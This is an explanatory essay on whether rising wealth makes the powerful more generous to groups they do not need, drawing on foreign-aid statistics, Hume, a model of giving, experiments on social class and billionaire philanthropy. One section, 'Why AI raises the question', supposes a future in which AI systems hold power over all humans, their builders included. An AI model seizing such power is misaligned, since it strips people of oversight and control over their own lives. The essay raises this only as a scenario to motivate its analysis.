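# Does growing wealth make powerful groups more generous to economically irrelevant ones?

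## What the question asks and how generosity is measured

Governments of rich countries have sent aid to poorer ones since the years after the Second World War. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, publishes yearly statistics on this official development assistance (ODA) going back to 1960. After adjusting for inflation, aid was four times as large in 2017 as in 1960, according to Development Initiatives' *Investments to End Poverty 2018*. Donor countries' income grew more than sixfold over the same period, so the share they gave fell from just over 0.5% to just over 0.3%. Both measures are valid, so whether donors became more generous as they grew richer depends on whether generosity means the amount given or the share of income given.

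Aid is one example of how the powerful treat groups whose work they do not need. They have often ruled or lived alongside such groups, which had no army worth fearing and frequently no vote. They gave some of these groups food, money or protected land, and took land from others or killed them. The question is both whether giving grows as the powerful get richer and whether wealth causes that growth, because other things could also lead them to give. The powerful may give because the group has some hold over them. They may leave a group alone because its land or energy is worth little to them, so they lose little by sparing it. Or they may care what happens to it.

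### Leverage and irrelevance

A group's leverage is its ability to reward or hurt the powerful through work, taxes, votes, revolt, military force or enforceable law. Work gives leverage when workers can withhold it and employers cannot cheaply replace them. Taxes give people leverage over a state that depends on them for revenue, since it collects less when they fall ill or leave. Voters can directly reward or punish politicians who want to stay in office. Revolt is rare and usually goes badly for those who try it, but the prospect of one can be enough to make a government spend. A group with its own fighters or a strong ally can inflict heavy losses on a conqueror even if it would lose the war. A treaty or constitutional right gives leverage only where courts will uphold it against the powerful and officials will obey the courts, so legal leverage usually depends on some other kind.

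An economically irrelevant group is one whose labour and purchases the powerful could lose with almost no harm to themselves. Such groups often lack leverage too, but not always. A pensioner who no longer works and spends very little is close to economically irrelevant, but still votes. Being useful to the powerful protects a group only if the group can withhold what it provides. A dairy farmer would have no business without cows, but the cows cannot bargain, and their usefulness brings them feed and shelter and then slaughter.

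Irrelevance is also a matter of degree, and it is hard to find a group of humans that had no leverage at all for long. Workers whose factory has closed still buy groceries and have relatives with jobs. A country with almost nothing to sell may have a harbour that a foreign navy wants, or a vote at the United Nations.

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1751) imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but had no leverage over them, being too weak in body and mind ever to make humans feel their resentment. Hume thought that humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not bind them, and the creatures could own nothing: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." Hume then compared real groups with these creatures and considered animals to be clearly in the same position.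 Europeans were "tempted" to imagine that American Indians were too, and so abandoned justice and even humanity in dealing with them. Women in many nations could own no property, but Hume believed that they could commonly win men over and so break up the male alliance against them. The example of the American Indians suggests that the powerful respond to the leverage they believe a group has, which may be less than it really has.

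Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, argues that humanity offers too little protection when it is the only protection left. In Hume's psychology, people can sympathize with any feeling creature, but they act on that sympathy mainly for those close to them, and nobody considers a person vicious for failing to help strangers. Humanity of this kind "feels extensive, but acts narrow". Wealth might change that, since a rich person can help a stranger while giving up less of what they care about. It might equally lead people only to give more to their friends. We can't tell from Hume's text which would happen, and the answer depends partly on what counts as generosity.

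### Four yardsticks

The simplest measure of generosity is the value of transfers, adjusted for inflation. A transfer is anything of value that the powerful hand over or protect without equal payment in return, such as a cash grant or a nature reserve. This measure helps show what recipients can buy, but it is a poor measure of the giver's willingness to give, because a giver who has become ten times richer can double a gift and hardly notice.

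The transfer share is the amount given divided by the giver's income. It is a better guide to willingness to give than the amount alone, and it falls whenever giving grows more slowly than income.

Neither figure measures whether the recipients have enough. That requires comparing what they receive with what they need, which changes with their number, with prices and with what has happened to them. *Official Development Assistance (ODA)* (2022), by the anti-poverty campaign ONE, puts the cost of reaching the United Nations' development goals in low-income and lower-middle-income countries at $1.4 trillion to $3 trillion a year. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) puts ODA in 2025 at $174.3 billion, which is roughly 6% to 12% of that cost. Aid isn't expected to cover the whole cost, since poor countries have budgets of their own, so the gap is better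 read as a measure of scale than as a shortfall in giving. Whether recipients have enough also depends on how aid is divided among them. Development Initiatives found that countries with 75% of the world's poorest people received 35% of the aid that donors assigned to particular countries in 2016.

The last measure is the net transfer, which is what the powerful give a group minus what they take from it or destroy. The OECD calculates a narrow version by subtracting repayments and interest on earlier loans from new grants and loans. A full account would also subtract seized land, unpaid labour, emptied fisheries and, for animals, their lives. Much of this is hard to price. It also tends to be missing from official figures because the same ministry rarely handles both the giving and the taking.

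The four can give different results for the same history. Suppose a kingdom rules a small forest people who have no vote and whose work it does not need. The kingdom pays for their food and clinics. It also fells timber in their forest without paying for it. Fifty years later, the kingdom's income has grown sixfold. The figures below are invented and are given in millions of crowns a year at constant prices.

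| | Year 1 | Year 50 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kingdom's income | 1,000 | 6,000 | six times as large |
| Amount given | 10 | 40 | four times as large |
| Share of income given | 1.0% | 0.67% | down by a third |
| Help the forest people need | 20 | 50 | two and a half times as large |
| Portion of need met | 50% | 80% | up |
| Timber taken | 4 | 50 | more than twelve times as large |
| Net transfer | +6 | −10 | from gain to loss |

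A minister could truthfully say that spending has quadrupled and now meets four fifths of the need, up from half. A critic could truthfully reply that the kingdom gives away a smaller share of its income than before and now takes more from the forest people than it gives them.

The best measure depends on the question. The share of income given suits a study of whether wealth changes people's willingness to give. The weak group itself has more reason to care about whether its needs are met and about the net transfer. If the giver's income grows a thousandfold and the share falls to a hundredth of what it was, the gift is still ten times larger, and the recipients may live very well on it. Much of the hope people place in a very rich future rests on this kind of arithmetic, which is correct but leaves out what the powerful take. If they take more as they grow richer, the weak group can end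 up worse off despite a larger gift.

### Three traps in the record

Even with the right measure of generosity, the effect of wealth is hard to isolate, partly because other changes usually accompany it. The countries that grew rich in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries mostly widened the vote as well. They built tax offices and civil services that could collect money and get it to a widow in a distant town, and many of their citizens came to think differently about poverty, race and animals. If spending on the weak rose over the same period, any of these changes could be responsible. The useful cases are those where some of these changes happen without the others, such as a state that grows rich on oil without needing its people's taxes, or a country that extends the vote in a single year while incomes barely move.

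The timing of changes in aid also provides a little evidence. Ahmad, Bosch and colleagues (2020), in *Six decades of ODA*, conclude that political will has driven aid more than economic growth has. They note that growth in OECD countries fell from over 5% a year in the 1960s to around 2%, while aid grew fastest in the 2000s. This is evidence against a simple link between growth and giving. It is weaker evidence about wealth, because donor countries were far richer in the 2000s than in the 1960s, despite their slower growth.

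Survivorship bias also distorts measures of generosity. Later spending records omit peoples whom settlers wiped out before the settlers' government grew rich, as well as species that have gone extinct, so a study of spending on the groups that remain will miss the worst cases. Population loss can even make a government look more generous when spending is measured per head. For example, a government might spend 1 million a year on a people of 100,000, or 10 a head. If disease and violence leave 10,000 survivors and the budget stays the same, spending rises tenfold, to 100 a head.

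Finally, what a government labels aid may be payment for something. Both sides in the Cold War used aid to win and keep allies, and the IMF (2005) attributes a significant fall in aid in the early 1990s to the war's end. The needs of the poorest countries had not shrunk. *Long-run Trends and Recent Developments in Official Assistance from Donor Countries*, a United Nations University working paper, found that donors diverted part of their aid to former communist economies and "trouble spots" in those years, and that real aid per person in sub-Saharan Africa fell by 40%.

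Recent figures raise the same problem. The OECD reports that in 2025 donor countries and the EU institutions gave Ukraine $44.9 billion in direct aid, compared with $28.1 billion for all the least developed countries combined. These sums exclude weapons because, as Our World in Data explains, ODA doesn't count military aid. Even so, European donors had their own security at stake in the war. A further 13.2% of ODA paid for refugees inside the donor countries. ONE calculates that the official aid total rose by 33.7% between 2019 and 2023, but that aid fell by 2% when Ukraine, refugee costs and COVID-19 spending are excluded.

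Excluding all such money would be too cynical, because Ukrainians and refugees plainly needed help, and the same dollar can serve both a donor's interest and a recipient's need. Cases where interest and need diverge, as they did in Africa after the Cold War, are better evidence because they show which of the two guides donors' giving.

### Ranking the cases by leverage

The historical cases vary widely in how closely they resemble Hume's powerless creatures. Workers in modern democracies who lose their jobs to machines or imports resemble them least. They have lost the leverage that came from their work, but they keep their access to the courts and their votes, which politicians compete for. The poor of earlier centuries, before they could vote, had less power, but they could riot, and in good years employers wanted their labour.

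People in poor countries cannot vote in the countries that send them aid. Their governments may have something to trade, such as minerals, a military base or cooperation on migration, but these give leverage to the government and not necessarily to its poorest citizens. Indigenous peoples are harder to classify because their position changed so much. In parts of North America, rival empires once courted them as military allies and trading partners. They lost most of that leverage as settlers came to outnumber them, and were often left with a treaty that the settlers' courts might not enforce.

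Farm animals have no leverage, but their owners profit from using them. Wild species also have no leverage, and the powerful have no economic use for most of them, so they are the closest example in the record of a group that is both powerless and economically irrelevant. The example is imperfect because some people care about whales or elephants and use their votes and donations on the animals' behalf. This gives the animals a kind of indirect leverage, but only for as long as those people have power themselves.

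The ranking has one serious weakness, which is that the groups become both weaker and less like the people who hold power as it moves from displaced workers to wild species. If generosity shrinks along the way, the cause could be lost leverage or lost fellow-feeling, and comparing cases will not fully separate the two. Changes within a single group are more informative, such as when a people gains the vote while its culture and its distance from the majority stay much the same.

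### Why AI raises the question

This is of more than historical interest because most people might not keep the leverage they have if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work better or more cheaply than people. Employers would no longer need human labour, and governments would no longer need taxes on wages. The argument that its proponents call the intelligence curse starts from this loss of economic leverage. If machines could also police and fight, revolt and military force would lose much of their threat. Votes and legal rights could outlast these other forms of leverage, but their value would depend on whether those who control the machines continue to respect them.

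This could happen in two different ways. In one future, a small number of people own powerful AI and everyone else does not. The owners are human, and they have relatives and old friends among the rest, grew up with the same moral ideas, and may want to be admired. They may also quarrel among themselves and look for allies. How rich people have treated poor people in the past is fairly direct evidence about this future, although past elites nearly always needed somebody's labour.

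In the other future, AI systems themselves hold power over all humans, including the people who built and once owned them. The human record is much weaker evidence here because what such systems cared about would come from their design and training. They might not share the sympathy Hume relied on, or its narrowness. The treatment of animals looks like the closer parallel because it involves different species and a large gap in ability, but humans have always been the powerful party there too.

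## How giving changes as the giver gets richer

People can keep their money or give it away, and in both cases each extra dollar does less good than the one before. Someone who already eats well gains little from a better dinner, and a family receiving aid that already has a year's food in store gains less from a second year's supply than it did from the first. Whether richer people give away a larger share of their income depends on which use loses value faster.

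### A model of one giver

Suppose a giver spends c on themselves and the recipient gets a benefit of g. One more unit of own spending is worth c^(−η) to the giver, where the curvature η sets how fast extra spending loses value. If c doubles, the next unit is worth half as much when η is 1 and a quarter as much when η is 2. One more unit for the recipient is worth α · g^(−θ) to the giver, where θ is the curvature on the recipient's side and α is the weight the giver puts on the recipient. If α is 0.01 and c and g are both 1, the giver values another unit for the recipient a hundredth as much as another unit for themselves.

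The giver does best by giving until the last unit is worth the same in either use. That condition, and the gift that follows from it, are:

c^(−η) = α · g^(−θ)

g = α^(1/θ) · c^(η/θ)

When the giver's own consumption rises by 1%, the gift rises by η/θ percent. The income elasticity of giving is slightly different, because income covers both the gift and the consumption, but it is above 1 exactly when η/θ is. So the share given rises with wealth if η is larger than θ and falls if it is smaller. The table shows the gift for three pairs of η and θ, with α at 0.01. Brackets show the gift as a share of the giver's total spending.

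| Giver's own consumption | η = 1, θ = 1 | η = 2, θ = 1 | η = 1, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 (1%) | 0.01 (1%) | 0.10 (9%) |
| 10 | 0.10 (1%) | 1 (9%) | 0.32 (3%) |
| 100 | 1 (1%) | 100 (50%) | 1 (1%) |

With both curvatures, η and θ, at 1, the giver hands over about 1% at any level of wealth. With η at 2 and θ at 1, luxuries lose their appeal faster than the recipient's needs are met. As the giver's consumption rises from 1 to 10, the gift grows a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1, or about 9% of the total. When consumption reaches 100, the giver hands over half the total. With η at 1 and θ at 2, the recipient's needs are met faster than luxuries lose their appeal. As consumption rises from 1 to 100, the gift grows from 0.1 to 1, but its share of the total falls from about 9% to 1%.

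Even with that falling share, the recipient gets more than the steady 1% would bring until the giver's consumption reaches 100. A high θ fits a small group with modest needs, because a giver can meet most of those needs and then spend on other things. If the group is so large or so poor that the thousandth dollar does nearly as much good as the first, a low θ fits better.

The bottom row also shows why it is hard to learn much from a rich person's giving in a single year. Two of the givers there donate 1%, but one has always given that share and the other used to give 9%.

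In this model, greater wealth increases giving only if the giver already cares about the recipient. If α is zero, the gift is zero at every level of wealth, because the giver places no value on what the recipient has. Even a tiny α can produce a large gift if the giver is rich enough. With both curvatures at 1 and an α of one in a million, someone with a trillion dollars gives a million. If α is negative, meaning that the giver wants the group to suffer, greater wealth lets the giver pay for more harm.

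### The price of giving

So far one unit of money has bought one unit of benefit. Let a unit of benefit now cost the giver p. The gift becomes:

g = (α · c^η / p)^(1/θ)

When the gift is leaving a group's land alone, p is the cost of sparing it, or what the powerful could have earned by taking it. Suppose both curvatures are 1, α is 0.01 and the giver's consumption is 100. The giver is willing to lose 1 for the group, so if taking a hectare would earn 1, the giver spares one hectare. Later the giver's consumption rises to 1,000, but new crops and roads raise the earnings from a hectare to 10. The giver now gives up 10, still about 1% of consumption, and still spares one hectare. If a hectare would earn 50 instead, the same 1% spares only a fifth of it.

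The recipient gains only if c^η grows faster than the price p. When η is 1, a price that rises as fast as the giver's consumption leaves the recipient with what they had before, whatever θ is. A constant share of a growing fortune therefore buys more only of things whose prices rise more slowly than the fortune. Food and medicine have tended to become cheaper relative to incomes. Land in a particular valley has not, because nobody can make more of it and it has more uses in a richer economy. The same growth could therefore leave a weak group better fed and also push it off its land.

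Governments also change the price of giving. *Gilded Giving 2026*, a critical report on American philanthropy from the left-leaning Institute for Policy Studies (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026), puts the tax subsidy for the richest donors at up to 73 cents per dollar. At that rate a donor gives up only 27 cents for each dollar that a charity receives, though published totals credit the donor with the whole dollar. With both curvatures at 1, the subsidy leaves the donor's own sacrifice unchanged and makes the donation 3.7 times as large. Households that pay little tax get little or no subsidy, so part of any gap in giving between rich and poor comes from the tax code.

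### Altruism, warm glow and status

The giver in the model is an altruist in the economist's sense, meaning that they care about what the recipient ends up with, including help from elsewhere. If recipients already have an amount G from the state or other donors, the giver adds α^(1/θ) · c^(η/θ) − G, or nothing if that is negative. With the curvatures η and θ both at 1, α at 0.01 and G at 1, a giver contributes nothing until their consumption passes 100. They give about 0.5% of their consumption when it is 200 and 0.9% when it is 1,000. So the share given can rise with wealth even when η and θ are equal, because help from others replaces a larger part of what a poorer giver would otherwise give.

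Giving can also be pleasant in itself, which economists call warm glow. Someone who gives for this reason enjoys it largely regardless of what the gift achieves, so they don't give less when others help, but they also don't give much more when need rises. If the cost of sparing a forest doubles, they may spend the same amount and spare half as much. A fairly small sum may also bring most of the glow, in which case θ is high and the share they give falls as they get richer.

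People who give for status want others to notice, and they are judged by how their donations compare with those of other rich people. They may therefore have to keep raising their gifts as their rivals' fortunes grow, which could keep the share of wealth they give from falling for a long time. But they choose causes that appeal to the people they hope to impress, such as opera houses. A group without leverage gains only if those people admire donors who help it.

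### Experiments on wealth and generosity

The model holds α fixed, but wealth might change it. In *Having Less, Giving More* (2010), the psychologist Paul Piff and colleagues argued that higher social class makes people less generous. Their explanation was that people with little money have to rely on others, so they pay closer attention to others and feel more compassion. With both curvatures at 1, the gift would not grow at all if α fell from 0.01 to 0.001 while the giver's consumption rose tenfold.

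Piff's group ran four studies, each with between 80 and 155 participants. In one, participants divided points between themselves and a stranger who had no say, and lower-class participants gave away more. Lower-class participants also thought people should donate a larger share of their salary to charity, gave more to a stranger in a trust game, and gave up more time to help a lab partner who had arrived late.

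Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015), in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior*, doubted that samples of this size could support the conclusion, so they used large household surveys. The German data covered the 2009 donations of 9,363 households, just over half of which had given something. They measured class with an index that combined income, education and the prestige of the household head's job. A household one standard deviation higher on the index, which is a typical distance from the average, had about twice the odds of giving. Including those that gave nothing, the average household donated 0.41% of its after-tax income, and households one standard deviation higher on the index gave roughly 0.16 percentage points more.

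The American results were similar but weaker. Among 32,090 households surveyed between 2005 and 2012, 44% had given to charity, and an increase of one standard deviation in class again about doubled the odds of giving. Households gave an average of 0.39% of their income, and the same increase in class added about 0.08 percentage points. These figures exclude gifts to churches, which partly pay for the congregation's own pastor and building. Korndörfer and colleagues ran eight studies, covering donations, volunteering, everyday help and a trust game with 1,421 players. Higher-class people did not behave less generously in any of them.

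These surveys also help explain the common claim that the poor give a larger share of their income than the rich. Korndörfer and colleagues cite American figures from 2007 in which donors with an average income of about $10,500 gave 4.3% of it, and donors averaging about $158,000 gave 2.1%. But those figures cover only households that gave. If, hypothetically, 20% of the poor households and 70% of the rich ones were donors, the average across all households would be 0.9% for the poor and 1.5% for the rich. Poor people who give are often generous, but most poor people give nothing, as one would expect if many have nothing to spare.

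Rich people may exaggerate their donations in surveys. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, avoided this problem by observing people who did not know they were in an experiment. They chose 180 rich households (average wealth about €2.5 million) and 180 poor ones (about €27,000) in a medium-sized Dutch city. An experimenter in a postal uniform then delivered a letter addressed to somebody else to each household. The envelope was semi-transparent, so the household could see a card from a grandfather to his grandson and the money enclosed with it. This was either a €5 or €20 banknote, or a bank-transfer card for the same amount that only the grandson could use.

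Rich households sent on 81% of the letters and poor households 38%. Some of that gap reflects a need for cash, since poor households sent on 28% of the envelopes with banknotes and 48% of those with transfer cards, which only the grandson could use. But a gap remained even for the transfer cards, because rich households sent on 86% of them. The researchers also posted 85 letters from the same neighbourhoods, and all but one arrived, so postal workers were not keeping them. To check whether poor households were less able to post a letter, the researchers offered a different set of households €20 to post an envelope, and 60% of the poor and 69% of the rich did so, a difference small enough to be chance.

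Chance and selective publication probably help explain why Piff's group found the opposite. Korndörfer and colleagues cite the psychologist Gregory Francis, who examined a companion paper in which Piff's group reported seven experiments linking high class to unethical behaviour. He calculated that even if the effect were real, seven experiments of that size would all succeed only about 2% of the time. Andreoni and colleagues add that two attempts to repeat the companion paper's findings failed, and that their own study had 90 households per group, when 23 would have been enough to detect an effect as large as that paper claimed. The studies also measured different things. Piff's group had students divide points in a laboratory, which cost them little, and asked people what share of a salary ought to be donated, which cost them nothing.

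The evidence favours the later studies. Wealth does not seem to make people callous in general, but this does not show that it makes them kind. The Dutch households differed in education and social standing as well as money, and Andreoni and colleagues say they cannot separate these. *Educational attainment is associated with unconditional helping behaviour*, a study that used lost letters in Australian suburbs, found that helping rose with residents' education and occupational level but not consistently with their economic resources. Returning a stranger's letter is also closer to honesty than to giving away one's own money.

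One result from the Dutch experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of money. Wages and benefits in the Netherlands are paid in the last week of the month, and poor households became about 8 percentage points less likely to return the letter with each week after payday. Rich households showed no such trend. Being short of money seems to leave people with less attention and cash to spare for strangers, so lifting people out of hardship may well make them more helpful. But this result tells us little about how giving changes when people who are already rich get richer.

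Andreoni and colleagues want to know whether the rich care more, so they control for the fact that rich people miss money less. For a group that lives on gifts, it matters much less whether a gift comes from caring more or from missing the money less. In the model, a giver who cares no more than before but has run out of good uses for money gives away a larger share.

### The share Americans give

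Better-off households give a somewhat larger share than worse-off ones in the same year, but the national share has not risen much as the country has grown richer, as it should have if wealth itself were the reason. Donors in the United States gave $617.2 billion in 2025, according to Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025*, which summarises the standard annual estimate. That is about 2% of GDP, and the share has stayed near that level for decades, while income per person more than doubled. The estimate's lead analyst, writing in Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026), puts the long-term growth of giving at 2.7% a year after inflation, close to the growth of the economy. American giving as a whole behaves much like the case with both curvatures at 1.

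*Key takeaways from Giving USA on 2025 philanthropy trends* (Uchida, 2026) reports that individual Americans gave 1.7% of their disposable income in 2025, down from peaks of 2.4% in 2000 and 2005. Some of the decline occurred because rich families increasingly give through foundations. Individuals' share of all donations fell from 80% in the late 1980s to 64% in 2025, while foundations' share rose from 7% to about 18%. But the share of American households that gave to charity also fell, from about two thirds in 2000 to just under half in 2018.

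The share of income people give may rise with class but not with national income because giving depends on how rich people are compared with those around them. The envelope experiment offers a hint of this, since households with higher incomes than others in their district returned more letters. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that relative wealth may bring a sense of responsibility. Education could produce the same pattern, as could the spread of government welfare, which would raise the G in the altruist's calculation and give donors less reason to add to it. The national figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but they are evidence against the simple forecast that everyone's generosity, as a share of income, will grow along with the economy.

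### The giving record of billionaires

Billionaires should be the best test, since their personal needs were met long ago. ProPakistani's *Many US Wealthiest Billionaires Are Also World’s Least Charitable to the Public* (2026) reports Forbes magazine's estimates of what the richest Americans have given over their lifetimes. The percentages are lifetime gifts divided by the sum of those gifts and current wealth.

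| | Net worth | Lifetime giving | Share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | $780 billion | $0.5 billion | 0.06% |
| Larry Page | $270 billion | $0.1 billion | 0.03% |
| Jeff Bezos | $250 billion | $4.7 billion | 1.85% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | $213 billion | $6.1 billion | 2.78% |
| Warren Buffett | $146 billion | $68.3 billion | 31.87% |
| Steve Ballmer | $141 billion | $6.5 billion | 4.41% |

The investor Warren Buffett is an extreme outlier among the eleven richest. The other ten had together given about 1.1%. Forbes counts only money that has gone out to charities, not money still held in a donor's own foundation.

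Rich lists understate how generous the rich are, because people who give away enough of their money drop off them. George Soros has given away an estimated 76% of his fortune, according to *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge* (Lake, 2026), and Chuck Feeney gave away all $8 billion of his. Only 19 of the 50 largest American donors of 2025 were among the country's 400 richest people, according to a contributor to a discussion in Fortune (2026). Lists of the largest donors overstate the generosity of the rich, but even these donors have given away a modest share of their wealth. The Business Standard's *America's most generous givers* reports that the 25 leading philanthropists had given $275 billion by the end of 2025. That was $34 billion more than a year earlier, but their fortunes had grown faster, so the total came to only 14% of their combined wealth, the lowest share since 2021.

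Giving looks smaller as a share of wealth than as a share of income, so the choice of measure affects how billionaires compare with everybody else. According to Business Insider, the economist Gabriel Zucman calculated that the ten richest Americans gave an average of 0.94% of their net worth in 2018. If a fortune grows by 7% in a year, 0.94% of it is more than 13% of the gain, while ordinary Americans give less than 2% of their disposable income. By that comparison, the ten were fairly generous on average. But Bill Gates, Buffett and Michael Bloomberg, the only ones who gave more than 1%, raised the average a great deal, and three of the others gave 0.0%.

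This spread among immensely rich people suggests that differences in α, or in what they want money for, matter more at the top than differences in wealth. Most billionaires must also value holding wealth for reasons other than spending it on themselves, such as control of a company, rank among other rich people, or the means to carry out a large plan. The simplest reading of the model leaves these reasons out. Without them, another million would be worth almost nothing to a billionaire, and even a slight concern for others would lead them to give away nearly everything, which most do not do. A tenth billion may add nearly as much control as the first did, so the curvature on wealth can be low even when the curvature on personal spending is very high, and someone with unlimited ambitions may never feel that they have money to spare.

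In 2010 Gates and Buffett founded the Giving Pledge, whose members promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity during their lives or at death. The Institute for Policy Studies' *The Giving Pledge at 15* reports that of the 22 American signers who had died, eight had given at least half, although some of the estates were not yet settled. Among the living Americans who signed in the first year, only one couple, Laura and John Arnold, had already given away more than half. They had given $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left.

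The living signers have broken no promise, since they may still give at death, but their fortunes have grown faster than their giving. The 32 first-year signers who were still billionaires had 166% more wealth than in 2010 after inflation, and they would have had to donate another $367 billion to fulfil their pledges at once. MacKenzie Scott, who signed in 2019, shows how hard it can be to keep up. She has given away more than $26 billion, much faster than most, but Fortune (2026) reports that she is still worth nearly $37 billion because of her Amazon shares. A spokeswoman for the Pledge told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it had "helped create new norms of generosity" and mobilised billions. That may be true, but it is hard to check, because nobody knows what the signers would have given without the Pledge, and people who sign are presumably more inclined to give than those who refuse.

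### How much reaches the poor

A billionaire's donation often sits in a foundation for some years before it reaches a working charity. The first-year Pledge signers had given an estimated $206 billion, 80% of it to private foundations, which the donor's family commonly controls. American law requires a foundation to spend about 5% of its assets each year. Collins and colleagues found that the median foundation with more than $1 billion paid out 5.1% in 2024, when foundations' investments returned an estimated 12%. Foundations set up by the living first-year signers paid out more, with a median of 9.2% in 2023.

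The Lilly Endowment comes close to a natural experiment on how sudden wealth affects an established giver. Its fortune comes from the drug company Eli Lilly, and the success of the company's new weight-loss drugs more than doubled the endowment's assets after 2022. According to Collins and colleagues, it paid out 3.4% of its assets in 2023, 3% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. The windfall increased the amount it gave, but the share dipped and then rose only to the legal minimum, so that rise may be due more to the law than to the wealth.

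Donor-advised funds delay money in a similar way. A donor puts money into an account, takes the tax deduction then, and later recommends grants to charities. The law sets no minimum payout. In 2025, four of the largest sponsors held an average of $6.84 for every dollar they granted. The poor have to wait for someone else to decide and cannot hurry the decision, though the delay is not always a loss to them, since invested money grows and can pay for more later.

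Most donations do not go to the poor. Religion received the largest share of American giving in 2025, $151.6 billion, and education, which includes wealthy universities, received $92 billion. Human services, which includes food banks and shelters, received $99.5 billion, and international affairs received $33 billion. Together, these last two categories made up about a fifth of all giving, or a little over 0.4% of GDP. That is only a rough guide to how much poor people receive, because churches run soup kitchens and some health charities treat people who cannot pay, while some human-services groups do not work with the poor.

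The largest gifts vary just as much in where they go. Uchida counts $19.2 billion in individual gifts of roughly $600 million or more in 2025. Scott's $6.65 billion went to numerous nonprofits, while Bloomberg, Gates and Buffett put $9.3 billion into foundations connected with them. Some foundation money, such as Gates's spending on vaccines, reaches the poorest people in the world. Poor people abroad are the closest match in these figures to an economically irrelevant group, but the whole international category, which includes more than relief, is only about 0.1% of American GDP.

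## Foreign aid as a share of rich countries' income

The American government gave $62 billion in foreign aid in 2023, according to Our World in Data. In 2025 it gave $29 billion, less than the $33 billion that private American donors gave to international causes. The country had not become poorer in between, so aid budgets depend on more than wealth. But aid figures go back to 1960, long enough to show how governments' giving changed as their countries' incomes multiplied. Because recipients have no vote in donor countries, aid is a better test of unforced giving than domestic welfare spending.

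### What counts as aid

ODA must promote the economic development and welfare of developing countries, and it must be a grant or a loan on easy terms. The main donors belong to the OECD's Development Assistance Committee, which keeps a list of eligible countries and territories. According to Our World in Data, the cost of using soldiers counts only when they deliver humanitarian aid, and peacekeeping counts only when closely related to development. A grant can meet these rules and still serve the donor, for example by paying for a road in a country whose government the donor wants as an ally.

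Loans are harder to count than grants because the donor gets money back. Before 2018, the OECD counted the full value of a loan when the donor paid it out and subtracted repayments as they arrived. Its headline figure now counts only the grant equivalent of a loan, which is the part that amounts to a gift. If a donor lends $100 million and the borrower's future payments are worth $70 million in today's money, the loan counts as $30 million of aid. The old method would have added $100 million to aid in the first year and subtracted it over the following decades as the borrower repaid.

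The OECD calculates that the new method raised total aid in 2025 by only 1.6%, so the total is still largely comparable with earlier years. The effect on individual countries was larger, raising Japan's figure by 19.9% and lowering Canada's by 28.5%.

Aid also has an official target of 0.7% of a donor's national income. According to the OECD, it grew out of an earlier target of 1%, first suggested by the World Council of Churches, that included private money. Governments could not control private flows, so discussion turned to a target for official aid alone. The economist Jan Tinbergen based his estimate on how much money poor countries needed from abroad to grow at a desirable rate, not on what donors could afford, and his work led to a proposal of 0.75% by 1972. In 1969 the Pearson Commission proposed 0.7% by 1975, or by 1980 at the latest, and a UN resolution adopted that figure in 1970.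 Switzerland did not adopt the target, and the United States declined to commit itself to any target or date. Nobody raised the target as donors grew richer.

### The share since 1960

Donors have moved away from the 0.7% target for most of the period. The 1960 and 2000 figures below come from a text on the chart site Voronoi. Statistics Norway's *Decline in development aid from OECD countries* (2002) reported a preliminary 0.22% for 2000 and called it a historical low. The 2023 figure comes from the OECD's *International aid rises in 2023 with increased support to Ukraine*, and the 2024 and 2025 figures come from a later OECD release.

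| Year | Aid as a share of donors' GNI |
|---|---|
| 1960 | 0.49% |
| 2000 | 0.21% |
| 2023 | 0.37% |
| 2024 | 0.34% |
| 2025 (preliminary) | 0.26% |
| 2026 (projected) | 0.23% |
| 2028 (projected) | 0.21% |

The share of income that donors gave as aid fell over these decades, while income per person in the median donor country rose about fourfold. The Center for Global Development's *Why is the World So Stingy?* (2020) puts that income at $10,445 in 1960 and $42,902 in its most recent data, after adjusting for inflation and for price differences between countries. The comparison is rough because the committee had ten members in 1960 and has more than tripled in size since.

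Development Initiatives found that aid quadrupled between 1960 and 2017, while donors' total income grew more than sixfold. This implies that each 1% of growth in donors' income came with, on average, at most about 0.77% more aid. Round and Odedokun (2003) calculate in *Aid Effort and its Determinants* that real aid grew by 2.26% a year between 1970 and 1999, but by only 0.36% a year per person in the developing countries, because their population was growing too. Relative to those countries' output, aid shrank by 1.47% a year.

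Plenty of need remained, which matters because donors might reasonably give a smaller share if recipients needed less. The Center for Global Development looked at countries where aid was worth more than 5% of national income. The median income per person in this group was $1,040 in 1960 and $1,770 in 2017. Donors were 10 times as rich as these countries in 1960 and 24 times as rich in 2017. Donors therefore still had very poor countries to give to, where an extra dollar would help a lot. Countries that grew out of poverty left the group, so its median income doesn't measure poverty in general.

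Absolute wealth is also a poor predictor of which countries give at all. China's average income in 2020 was between those of Britain and the United States in 1960. Britain gave 0.56% of its income in 1960 and the United States gave 0.54%, but the Center for Global Development estimates China's comparable giving at about 0.04%. Governments seem to become donors when their countries are rich compared with others, much as relative position seemed to matter for household giving. Relative income is not the only difference, though, since Britain still had colonies in 1960 and both Britain and the United States were competing with the Soviet Union for allies.

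### The cuts of 2025 and after

Aid fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, the largest annual fall on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9%, which accounted for three quarters of the total decline. Of the 34 donors, 26 gave less than the year before, and the five largest all made cuts in the same year for the first time. Germany cut its aid by 17.4% but still became the largest donor. Its lead over the United States was only $135 million, so the final figures for 2025, which the OECD is due to publish in December 2026, could reverse the order.

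Short-run changes in income have predicted aid poorly throughout this decade. In 2020, aid grew by 4% even though the economy shrank by 4.1%. In 2025, donors cut aid even though the OECD puts economic growth that year at 1.7%.

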